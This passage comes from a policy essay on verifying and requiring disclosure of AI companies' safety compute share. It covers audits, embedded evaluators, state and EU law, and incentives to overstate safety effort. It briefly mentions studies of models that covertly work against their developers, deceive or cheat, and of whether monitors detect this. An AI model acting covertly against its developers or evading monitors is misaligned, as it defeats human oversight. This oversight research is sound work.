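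The company publishes the results in a report, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor verifies it. The report includes the division of compute, the method, an estimated error rate, a description of the random sample of about 30 projects, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

Dean and Larsen also want the company to publish its figures where false reports carry penalties. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with real penalties. They admit that executives could still lie, that staff could mislead their own leaders, and that figures could become skewed in a convenient direction without anyone meaning to deceive. But they expect liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers much more carefully before signing them. This seems plausible. By one account,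 nobody had told OpenAI's Superalignment team how to calculate its 20%, and a chief executive who faced penalties for getting that figure wrong would have wanted to settle the method first.

### How much error can a safety share bear?

Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version of their audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then be under heavy pressure to understate their capabilities research. Errors could come from misclassified work or from compute outside the company's accounts. They argue that auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure.

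"About 6%" could mean 6 percentage points of all compute or 6% of the reported figure, and the difference is enormous for a small share:

| Claimed safety share | Possible range if the error is 6 points | Possible range if the error is 6% of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0% to 12% | 5.6% to 6.4% |
| 25% | 19% to 31% | 23.5% to 26.5% |

The first reading probably fits their purpose better, since they want to know how much compute could evade a cap. If so, an audit that met their target could not distinguish a company that spends 6% of its compute on safety from one that spends none. It could show that a company claiming 25% was making a serious effort, but a regulator who wanted to be sure of at least 25% would have to require the company to report 31%.

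The comparison is even worse for Anthropic's published 6%, which was a share of research compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, research takes up 68% of all compute, so 6% of research compute would be 4.1% of the total, which is smaller than an error of 6 percentage points.

But that is too pessimistic about safety shares. Dean and Larsen's auditors have to find work that a company would rather not show them, while a company that wants a high safety share will gladly show auditors every job it counts as safety. Unseen compute therefore distorts a safety share much less than it distorts a cap. Suppose a company reports 100 units of compute, of which 6 go to safety and 15 to capabilities research, and it uses another 10 units for capabilities research that it doesn't report. The true safety share is 6 / 110, or 5.5%, close to the reported 6%. The true capabilities share is 25 / 110, or 22.7%,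 about one and a half times the reported 15%.

The greater danger for a safety share is misclassified work, and auditors can measure this kind of error by sampling. They could draw jobs at random from the whole log, with larger jobs more likely to be chosen, read the code and data, and classify each job themselves. For a true share p and a sample of n jobs, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

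With p at 6%, about 240 jobs would give a margin of 3 points, and about 2,200 would give a margin of 1 point. A sample of 30 would give a margin of 8.5 points, which is useless for this purpose. (Dean and Larsen's 30 published descriptions have a different job, which is to let readers spot padding.)

Frequent reports help average out random errors but not a consistent bias. If each report is off by 6 points in a random direction, the average of a year's 26 reports will typically be off by only about 1.2 points. But if the company always resolves doubtful cases in its own favour, every report is wrong in the same direction and the average is no better than a single report. Readers can still learn from changes in the reported share. If a company consistently overstates its share by 3 points, a reported fall from 9% to 6% means that the true share also fell by 3 points.

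### Evaluators inside the companies

Checking a claimed share of compute requires access to the company's logs, which companies don't want to make public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly because they are commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to show such information to embedded evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

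An outsider can't check a claimed share of compute by testing the finished model, because the model contains no record of how many chip-hours its developer spent on making it safe. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only the final version also can't assess many risks, because these depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs.

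In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR publishes its own results, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

METR's first large report under this kind of access came out on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and used about fifteen interviews and internal data, including training compute and headcount.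 METR took no payment but used free tokens (units of model use) from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions but states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could accelerate other AI developers. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

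Such redactions might matter less for a check on a safety share. METR was answering a broad question from evidence with several plausible interpretations, so readers who can't see the evidence can't judge the answer. To check a safety share, an evaluator would only have to publish a percentage, a margin of error and its rules for classifying the work, none of which would help a rival train a better model. The total number of chip-hours is more sensitive, and Anthropic might well remove it. Without that total, readers couldn't tell whether a rise in the share meant that safety work had grown or that other work had shrunk.

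METR has also shown that an insider can catch a public statement that is accurate but unhelpful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with the private version of the same risk report. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought that the models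 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A company could describe its safety share in the same way, by choosing whichever true statement sounds best, and only someone who has seen the other true statements it could have made can point this out.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't a meaningful check because it has too little independence, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

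The complaint about independence is fair, although METR's criticism of the August report suggests that it is willing to embarrass its host. The number of staff needed depends on the sample size. If an evaluator needs 15 minutes to classify a job, one person could classify a sample of 240 in 60 hours, within a two-week reporting period. A sample of 2,200 would take 550 hours, or about seven people working full time in the same period. METR's team could produce a rough check of a safety share every two weeks, but not a precise one unless AI did much of the reading.

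Authority is the hardest of the three to fix by agreement. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for a future law, which could give them a right to stay. So far, companies have made only voluntary promises, including a pledge under a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

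### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced something narrower, with four organisations each examining an agreed subject:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
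| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); a possible second study of its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

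NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce, one of the assessors, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access is not comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

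The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. OpenAI also approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

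Mowshowitz reports that under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That restriction would matter a great deal for safety spending. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

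If this rule had applied in 2023, when the Superalignment team was asking for chips and not getting them, an evaluator who heard the team's complaints inside OpenAI could have published them without OpenAI's agreement only if the evaluator could also see the records of computing jobs. An evaluator with those records would have had little need for the complaints.

None of the subjects in the table covers how OpenAI divides its compute, and no embedded evaluator appears to have published a check of any company's safety share. METR has probably come closest, because it had Anthropic's data on training compute and headcount, but it used the data to study how fast the company's models were improving. METR was already working at Anthropic when the company published its 6% figure in September, and checking that figure would be a natural next task.

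Other outside auditors could also do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. A thorough check of a safety share needs two kinds of skill. An accounting firm may be better at matching logs to invoices, while a safety laboratory is better placed to judge whether an experiment on deception should count toward the share.

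### Records that need less trust

An auditor who reads a company's logs still has to trust that the company wrote them honestly. Researchers are working on technical methods that would reduce the need for trust, mostly for use in international agreements, where the two sides may be rival governments.

A chip, or the equipment that connects it to other chips, could regularly record how heavily the chip had been used and add a digital signature, a code that lets an auditor detect later changes. The auditor would add up the signed records and compare the total with the company's log. Some AI chips can already prove to a remote computer that they are genuine and have loaded approved software, which is part of what this method requires. But no frontier developer is known to give auditors usage records signed by its chips. Inspectors would also need a way to check large numbers of chips for hidden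 flaws, and companies will keep using their existing chips for years.

Signed usage records would confirm the amount of compute but not its purpose. To check what a training run did, an auditor could repeat part of it. The company would save copies of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the code and data. It would give the auditor a fingerprint of each file, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file that changes completely if anyone alters it. The auditor would later pick a few intervals at random, rerun the training from one saved copy to the next, and check whether the result matches.

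Rerunning a sample of intervals takes only a small part of the original compute. If the company has misdescribed 5% of the intervals, an auditor who reruns 60 intervals has a 95% chance of picking at least one misdescribed one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The method has two main difficulties. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations, so an honest rerun may not match exactly, and the auditor has to decide how much difference to allow. The auditor's machine also has to handle the company's most valuable code and perhaps its customers' data. Proposed solutions include a sealed machine that can send out very little information and wipes its memory afterwards, but researchers have not settled how to build one that both sides would trust.

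Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that second difficulty. They prove mathematically that a computation followed stated rules and reveal nothing else about it. In principle, a company could prove that it had trained a model with a particular program without showing anyone the data. So far, producing such a proof has taken far more computing than the job itself, which makes the method impractical for large training runs.

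All of these methods would be more useful for checking a cap on capabilities research than for checking a safety share. They can establish how much compute a company used, or that a certain program ran on certain data, but someone still has to decide whether the program was safety research. Misclassification is the larger problem for a safety share. The methods would at least guarantee that the auditor was classifying jobs the company actually ran.

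Companies could adopt one part of this now with little effort. Every two weeks, when a company publishes its division of compute, it could also publish a fingerprint of the complete job log. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the log's contents. If an auditor arrived a year later, the company could not rewrite the log undetected to match its claims, because the altered log would produce a different fingerprint.

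## What do laws and codes make companies reveal about safety resources?

Nothing requires a company to publish such a fingerprint, or the division of compute that it would protect. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have rules that make frontier developers write documents about safety, but none of these rules requires a figure for safety staff, money or compute. The European code of practice comes closest, because companies that follow it must describe some of their safety resources to a regulator, but they need not publish the description.

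### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A laboratory with little revenue of its own can therefore still count as large if it is part of a big company.

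A large developer has to publish a safety framework that "describes how" it approaches ten subjects. Most of them concern risk, such as how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. The ninth comes closest to resources: "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes." A company could cover that with a paragraph about which committee meets when, without saying how many people work for the committee or whether they can get chips.

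The report that accompanies each new model is no more revealing. It includes details such as the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and "other steps taken" under their frameworks. Normally every three months, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally.

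One clause could still make a promise about resources legally binding. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose a company wrote into its framework that safety research would get at least 5% of research compute every quarter. Falling short would then break the law, and the company couldn't drop the promise without publicly explaining why. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation, whereas OpenAI's 20% pledge carried no penalty.

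A million dollars is small compared with what a company could save, though. A company that normally spends $200 million a year on safety compute would save $25 million by giving its safety team half its usual chips for one quarter. The clause also applies only to what a company has chosen to write down, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving the number out. Dean and Larsen want companies to start by stating in this framework how they divide their compute, but this will be voluntary unless California adds compute to the list of subjects.

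New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds as California's law and lists the same ten subjects almost word for word. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, so a governance paragraph with little detail may be riskier than in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

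Each large developer must also file a statement at least every two years with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. If the company is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The office still may not know how many people at the company work on safety.

But the office could try to require companies to disclose a safety share by regulation, without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". The law's examples include information after an incident and copies of safety frameworks, and the list is open-ended. Companies would probably reply that spending figures are nothing like the examples, and a court might agree. Even so, of the three state laws, New York's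 offers the shortest route to a mandatory figure. From 2028 the office must also report every year to the governor and legislature, and it can recommend changes to the law.

### Illinois and its auditors

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act covers the same ten subjects and sets the same maximum penalties as New York's law, but adds an annual audit by an outside firm from January 2028.

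The auditor and the company must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

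The audit checks whether the company follows the law's rules on frameworks and reports, including the rule that it must comply with its own framework. If the framework contains no promise about resources, the auditor has nothing to compare the budget with.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for such implementation". This could cover resources, since a head of safety who has a title but can't get chips isn't empowered in any ordinary sense. An auditor who read the requirement this way would ask what budget that person controls and how often the company's leaders refuse their requests. Asking this at OpenAI in early 2024 would presumably have revealed the Superalignment team's refused requests for compute. But an auditor could also check only that the organisation chart shows somebody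 senior in charge.

Illinois calls for audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which auditors will find hard to apply to a word like "empowerment" until they have some experience with AI companies. The audit report must list the auditor's own personnel, but it need not include the number of people the company employs on safety.

If an auditor did write down a compute figure, the company could redact it as a trade secret, as long as it explained in general terms what it had removed and why. State officials have a right to see only the redacted audit report, so the people who would have to act on a shortage of safety resources might never see the number.

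### What lawmakers dropped

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in July 2025 and lists no duty to report safety staff, money or compute. The committee's summary of SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, doesn't mention one either. The California record therefore doesn't support the suspicion that an early draft required spending figures and lobbyists got them removed.

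California and New York both dropped audit requirements from their AI bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank. California's lawmakers added outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote. The audits would have started only in 2030, because the committee thought the "nascent industry" of AI auditors needed time to grow. New York's bill had a similar requirement at first, but it met fierce opposition and the signed text left it out.

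According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final New York law also lacks the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. This matters especially for information about safety resources, because most of what the public knows about OpenAI's compute pledge came from insiders.

Two smaller changes to California's bill also reduced what companies must make public. The July draft would have made developers publish the "time and extent" of the access they gave outside testers before releasing a model. Testing time is a safety resource, and this was the closest the draft came to measuring one. The final law requires only a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved. The draft would also have made companies post their assessments of internal risks on their websites, but under the final law they send summaries to the state in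 confidence.

CSIS's findings suggest why spending never got into the bill. CSIS concludes that the heaviest proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. California's lawmakers wrote into SB 53 that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice". They had no such practice to copy for spending, because in 2025 no frontier developer was publishing the share of its resources that went to safety. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's figure for one week in July 2026 may matter more as a precedent than as data, although disclosure by one company isn't yet an industry practice.

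### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious federal proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed. No version of any bill is known to require companies to report a figure for safety spending, so the more useful question is whether the bills' other powers would lead companies to reveal one.

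The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the oldest of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. In that version, licensed private assessors called "independent verification organizations" would examine developers. PolicyRisk, which summarises pending bills, reports that developers could keep sensitive material confidential but would have to give the regulator unredacted copies. The public could not obtain the assessments through freedom-of-information requests. So if an assessor recorded how many people and chips supported a safety claim, the regulator would learn the numbers but investors would not. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three.

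Congress has considered requiring some disclosures about staff. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, the June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, would have required disclosures about mass layoffs related to AI. The number of AI safety staff at a company would be no harder to collect, once someone had defined who counts as safety staff.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator that can refuse approval has the leverage to request extensive information, including how much time and compute a company spent on testing. But it might not ask for those figures, and it might not publish them if it did.

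The proposed SAFE AI Act goes furthest. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. Hashim and colleagues report that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, the government might well need to know how companies divide their compute, and Lifland and Dean and Larsen designed their audits for this purpose. The government would then learn the share that goes to safety as a by-product. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after passage, so they would begin in mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

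### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts special obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model falls into this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show that they meet these obligations by following a voluntary code of practice, whose relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

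Commitment 8 of the code covers who manages severe risks inside a company and what resources they have. The company assigns responsibility at every level, from the board down to the teams. The arrangement that the code treats as sufficient includes at least one senior executive who monitors how the company handles risk and is not also in charge of research or products. Under Measure 8.2, the board must oversee the resources these people get, which must be "appropriate for the systemic risks". They include "human resources", "financial resources" and "computational resources", as well as access to information.

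Measure 8.2 of the code requires companies to provide appropriate staff, money and compute, which none of the three American state laws mentions in this way. But it doesn't require companies to report these resources, and the code sets no amount. The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing and reducing risk, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

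Other parts of the code set out what the company must tell the regulator, the European AI Office. The company's safety framework must explain how it allocates responsibility for risk, and the Office gets an unredacted copy. This requirement covers who is in charge more clearly than how much they can spend.

A more useful requirement is in Measure 7.3. For each model, the company sends the Office a report that includes "a description of the access and other resources provided to" the internal and external teams that evaluate it. An appendix lists what these teams should have, including "adequate compute budgets", "adequate staffing" and support from engineers. The drafters gave a number for time, with at least 20 business days considered appropriate for most evaluations. The Office could therefore object straight away if a company gave its testers three days, but it would have to decide how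 many staff are adequate before objecting to a team of four.

Companies must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their handling of risk and give the Office this information on request, so the Office could presumably ask how a board set a safety team's budget.

Companies normally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Over a few years, the Office could therefore collect descriptions from every company that signed and compare them over time, which nobody else can do. A company may send a full report up to 15 business days late if the Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The interim version need not describe the evaluators' resources, but this is a minor gap for a regulator interested in trends.

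A bigger gap is that the description covers only evaluation. Suppose a company employs 300 people on safety, of whom 40 evaluate models and 260 do other work, such as researching deception or building monitors. If it cuts the second group to 130, its safety headcount falls by 43%, but the description of its evaluation teams can stay the same. Measure 8.2 might still apply to some of the second group, since they help reduce risk, but the company doesn't have to describe their resources unless the Office asks.

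The public sees much less. Companies publish summaries of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The model report summary must describe the risk assessment's results and the safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to describe the resources.

This arrangement does little about signal jamming, because investors still can't see the spending. The Office might prevent the worst cuts by telling a company that its resources are no longer appropriate, but it would need enough staff to notice them. The experts who led the drafting recommended that the Office's AI safety unit grow to 100 people, but they didn't recommend a headcount for companies.

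Breaking the code does not itself lead to a fine, because signing is voluntary. But a company that fails to meet the AI Act's obligations can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

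### Promises to governments

Companies have also made non-binding promises to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies (20, by CSIS's count) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to managing severe risks, and to keep investing in their ability to do so. They also promised to be open with the public about how they carried out these commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

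Together, these promises go further than any of the laws. A company that has promised sufficient resources, and public transparency about that promise, ought to tell the public something about its resources. OpenAI signed the same month it disbanded the Superalignment team. More than two years later, only Anthropic is known to have published a safety share, and nobody is responsible for deciding what "sufficient" means or following up with companies that say nothing. CSIS counts the Seoul commitments among the lightest-touch texts it compared, and thinks they probably reflect weeks of negotiation with the companies before the summit.

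The Hiroshima Process, begun by the G7 group of rich democracies, led to a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework in which companies publish answers about how they follow that code. In one section, companies describe how they advance research and investment in areas such as safety and security. A company can answer fully by listing projects and partnerships. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all agreed to take part in the first round, but it produced no known figure for the share of any company's resources that goes to safety. The questionnaire and the place to publish the answers already exist, so the OECD would have the beginnings of an international standard if it also asked companies how much they devote to safety.

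The newest promise is the White House accord of September 2026, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The accord is not known to require any figure for safety resources, and the hiring deadline does not settle what the auditor will examine. An auditor hired to test whether safeguards work may never look at the log of computing jobs. If companies and auditors are still negotiating their contracts this month, it would be far easier to add a check of the safety share now than after the work begins.

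### Cost and trade secrets

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. The bill did not require spending reports, and these groups would be unlikely to welcome one that did. The Trump administration's AI plan, which CSIS quotes, calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation".

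To check a company's report on safety compute, an outside reviewer could examine a sample of 240 computing jobs every two weeks. At 60 hours per sample, this would take 1,560 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Even a reviewer paid $500,000 a year would cost only 0.1% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The company would have to spend more than this on logging and classifying its own jobs, especially in the first year, but a company that rents or owns billions of dollars' worth of chips presumably keeps records of what it runs on them.

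Conflicting rules would be a more serious problem. If California counted misuse filters as safety and New York didn't, one company would have to publish two safety shares, and readers would struggle to know what either meant. The states could avoid this by using the same definition, as they have already done for "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk". Or they could require companies to report each category separately, such as research, filters and security, and let readers add up the ones they count as safety.

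The committee that examined SB 53 also recorded the broader objection that evidence on AI risks is still too limited to justify regulation and that early safeguards could stifle innovation. This is a poor argument against disclosure, whatever its merits against a ban or a licence, because better reports from companies are one way to get the missing evidence.

Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to making companies report compute. A rival who knew a company's total chip-hours, and how many went into training, could estimate how large its next model would be. The laws in all three states let companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, so companies might withhold the compute figures unless lawmakers wrote the reporting duty carefully.

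A percentage reveals much less than a total, and Anthropic has already chosen to publish one. But if companies published percentages often, a rival who saw the safety share drop suddenly might guess that a large training run had begun. A quarterly average would hide most of these changes. Companies could send the totals and more frequent figures to a regulator in confidence, much as they already send unredacted reports to the AI Office, while investors and the public would still see the quarterly average.

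### The texts compared

The table is current as of 4 December 2026. "None known" means that no requirement on safety resources in that text is publicly known.

| Instrument | Status | Who is covered | What it requires on safety resources | Who sees the information | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | No figure or description; only "internal governance practices" | Public, with redactions; some summaries go only to the state | $1 million per violation |
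| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but the regulator may add reporting duties | Public, with redactions; some reports go only to the state | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California | No figure; an auditor assesses the "empowerment" of senior staff | Public and state officials, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million |
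| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Frontier developers | None known | In the July version, the regulator sees unredacted assessments | Government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Developers of advanced models | None known | Not known | Government could refuse approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | None known; government evaluators would work inside companies | Not known | Government could block a dangerous model; liability for harm to third parties |
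| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Providers of the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | "Appropriate" staff, money and compute; a description of resources for evaluation teams | AI Office; the public gets at most a summary | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | 20 companies | "Sufficient resources", with no figure | Public, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | None |
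| OECD reporting framework | Voluntary | Companies that choose to take part | A description of research and investment | Public | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies that joined | None known; developers are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Not known | None known |

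## What stops a company from overstating its safety effort?

No law requires an AI company to publish its safety share, but companies still talk about safety in advertisements, recruiting, letters to senators and investor filings. A reputation for safety is worth money, and outsiders can rarely check what the companies say.

### Who rewards a reputation for safety

Customers are the most obvious audience for a company's safety claims. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, claiming they had deceived users about ChatGPT's dangers. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) includes posts in which OpenAI assured parents that the chatbot was safe for teenagers. It also puts OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion, up from about $17 billion less than four years earlier. Nearly all of that rise surely came from the product, but if OpenAI's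 reputation for safety accounted for even a thousandth of the valuation, it would be worth $850 million.

A company can benefit from overstating its safety effort. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work for a company that seems to share their worry, and Jan Leike has called OpenAI's 20% compute pledge a retention tool. Regulators have less reason to be strict with a company they trust. Investors may pay more for a company that seems less likely to cause a disaster.

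Safety claims can also advertise how powerful a model is. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, sympathises with cynics who think Anthropic frightens people as marketing. The company announced that its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release, then two months later released Fable, a version with guardrails. Thompson can believe that the caution was justified, but customers who hear that a model is too dangerous to release will also conclude that it is very good.

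The invented company in Dean and Larsen's proposal gives 4% of all its compute to research that might count as safety. It could overstate this effort by claiming 10%, which is false. It could also count its misuse filters as safety work, leave them out of the total and report 11.8%, which is arithmetically correct but badly misleading. Or it could say that safety is central to everything it does, which nobody can disprove. All three can be safetywashing, but the law can do much more about the false figure than about the claim nobody can disprove.

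### When a false claim pays

A company that cares only about money gains from a false claim when

G > p × F

Here G is what the company gains from the claim, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that someone catches the company and makes it pay. If there is a 50% chance that someone discovers the truth, a 40% chance that the authorities then sue and a 50% chance that they then win, p is only 10% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5).

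Under California's SB 53, the maximum fine for a false statement is $1 million per violation. If a company has a 10% chance of being fined that amount, the expected fine is $100,000. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $100,000 in about a minute and $1 million in under eleven minutes. A company just over the law's $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than a day.

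Suppose the company that saves $25 million by halving its safety team's chips for one quarter tells the public that nothing has changed.

| Chance of paying (p) | Expected fine under SB 53 | Fine needed to cancel the $25 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.1 million | $250 million |
| 50% | $0.5 million | $50 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $25 million |

The company would profit from the lie even if it were certain to get caught, because the maximum fine is smaller than the saving. According to the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Even $10 million is less than the saving. However, the law counts each violation separately, so a company that repeated the claim in 25 documents might face 25 fines if a court treated each document as a violation.

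The fine isn't all that a company stands to lose. If R is the cost of losing people's trust, the condition becomes

G > p × (F + R)

With p at 10% and a $1 million fine, the company breaks even when R is $249 million. For a company worth $850 billion, that is a 0.03% fall in value, less than many share prices move on an ordinary day. So a company might have good reason to tell the truth despite the trivial fine, if outsiders find out about the lie and care about it.

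### What unchecked climate claims suggest

Pledges to cut carbon emissions offer some evidence on whether outsiders care if companies keep their promises. Companies usually make these pledges voluntarily, get praise at once, and face few questions when the deadline arrives.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed their targets, and outsiders could not tell from the reports of another 320 (31%) whether they had met theirs. Companies' press coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings improved when they announced the targets, but the researchers found no significant change in share prices, press coverage, ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders when companies missed them.

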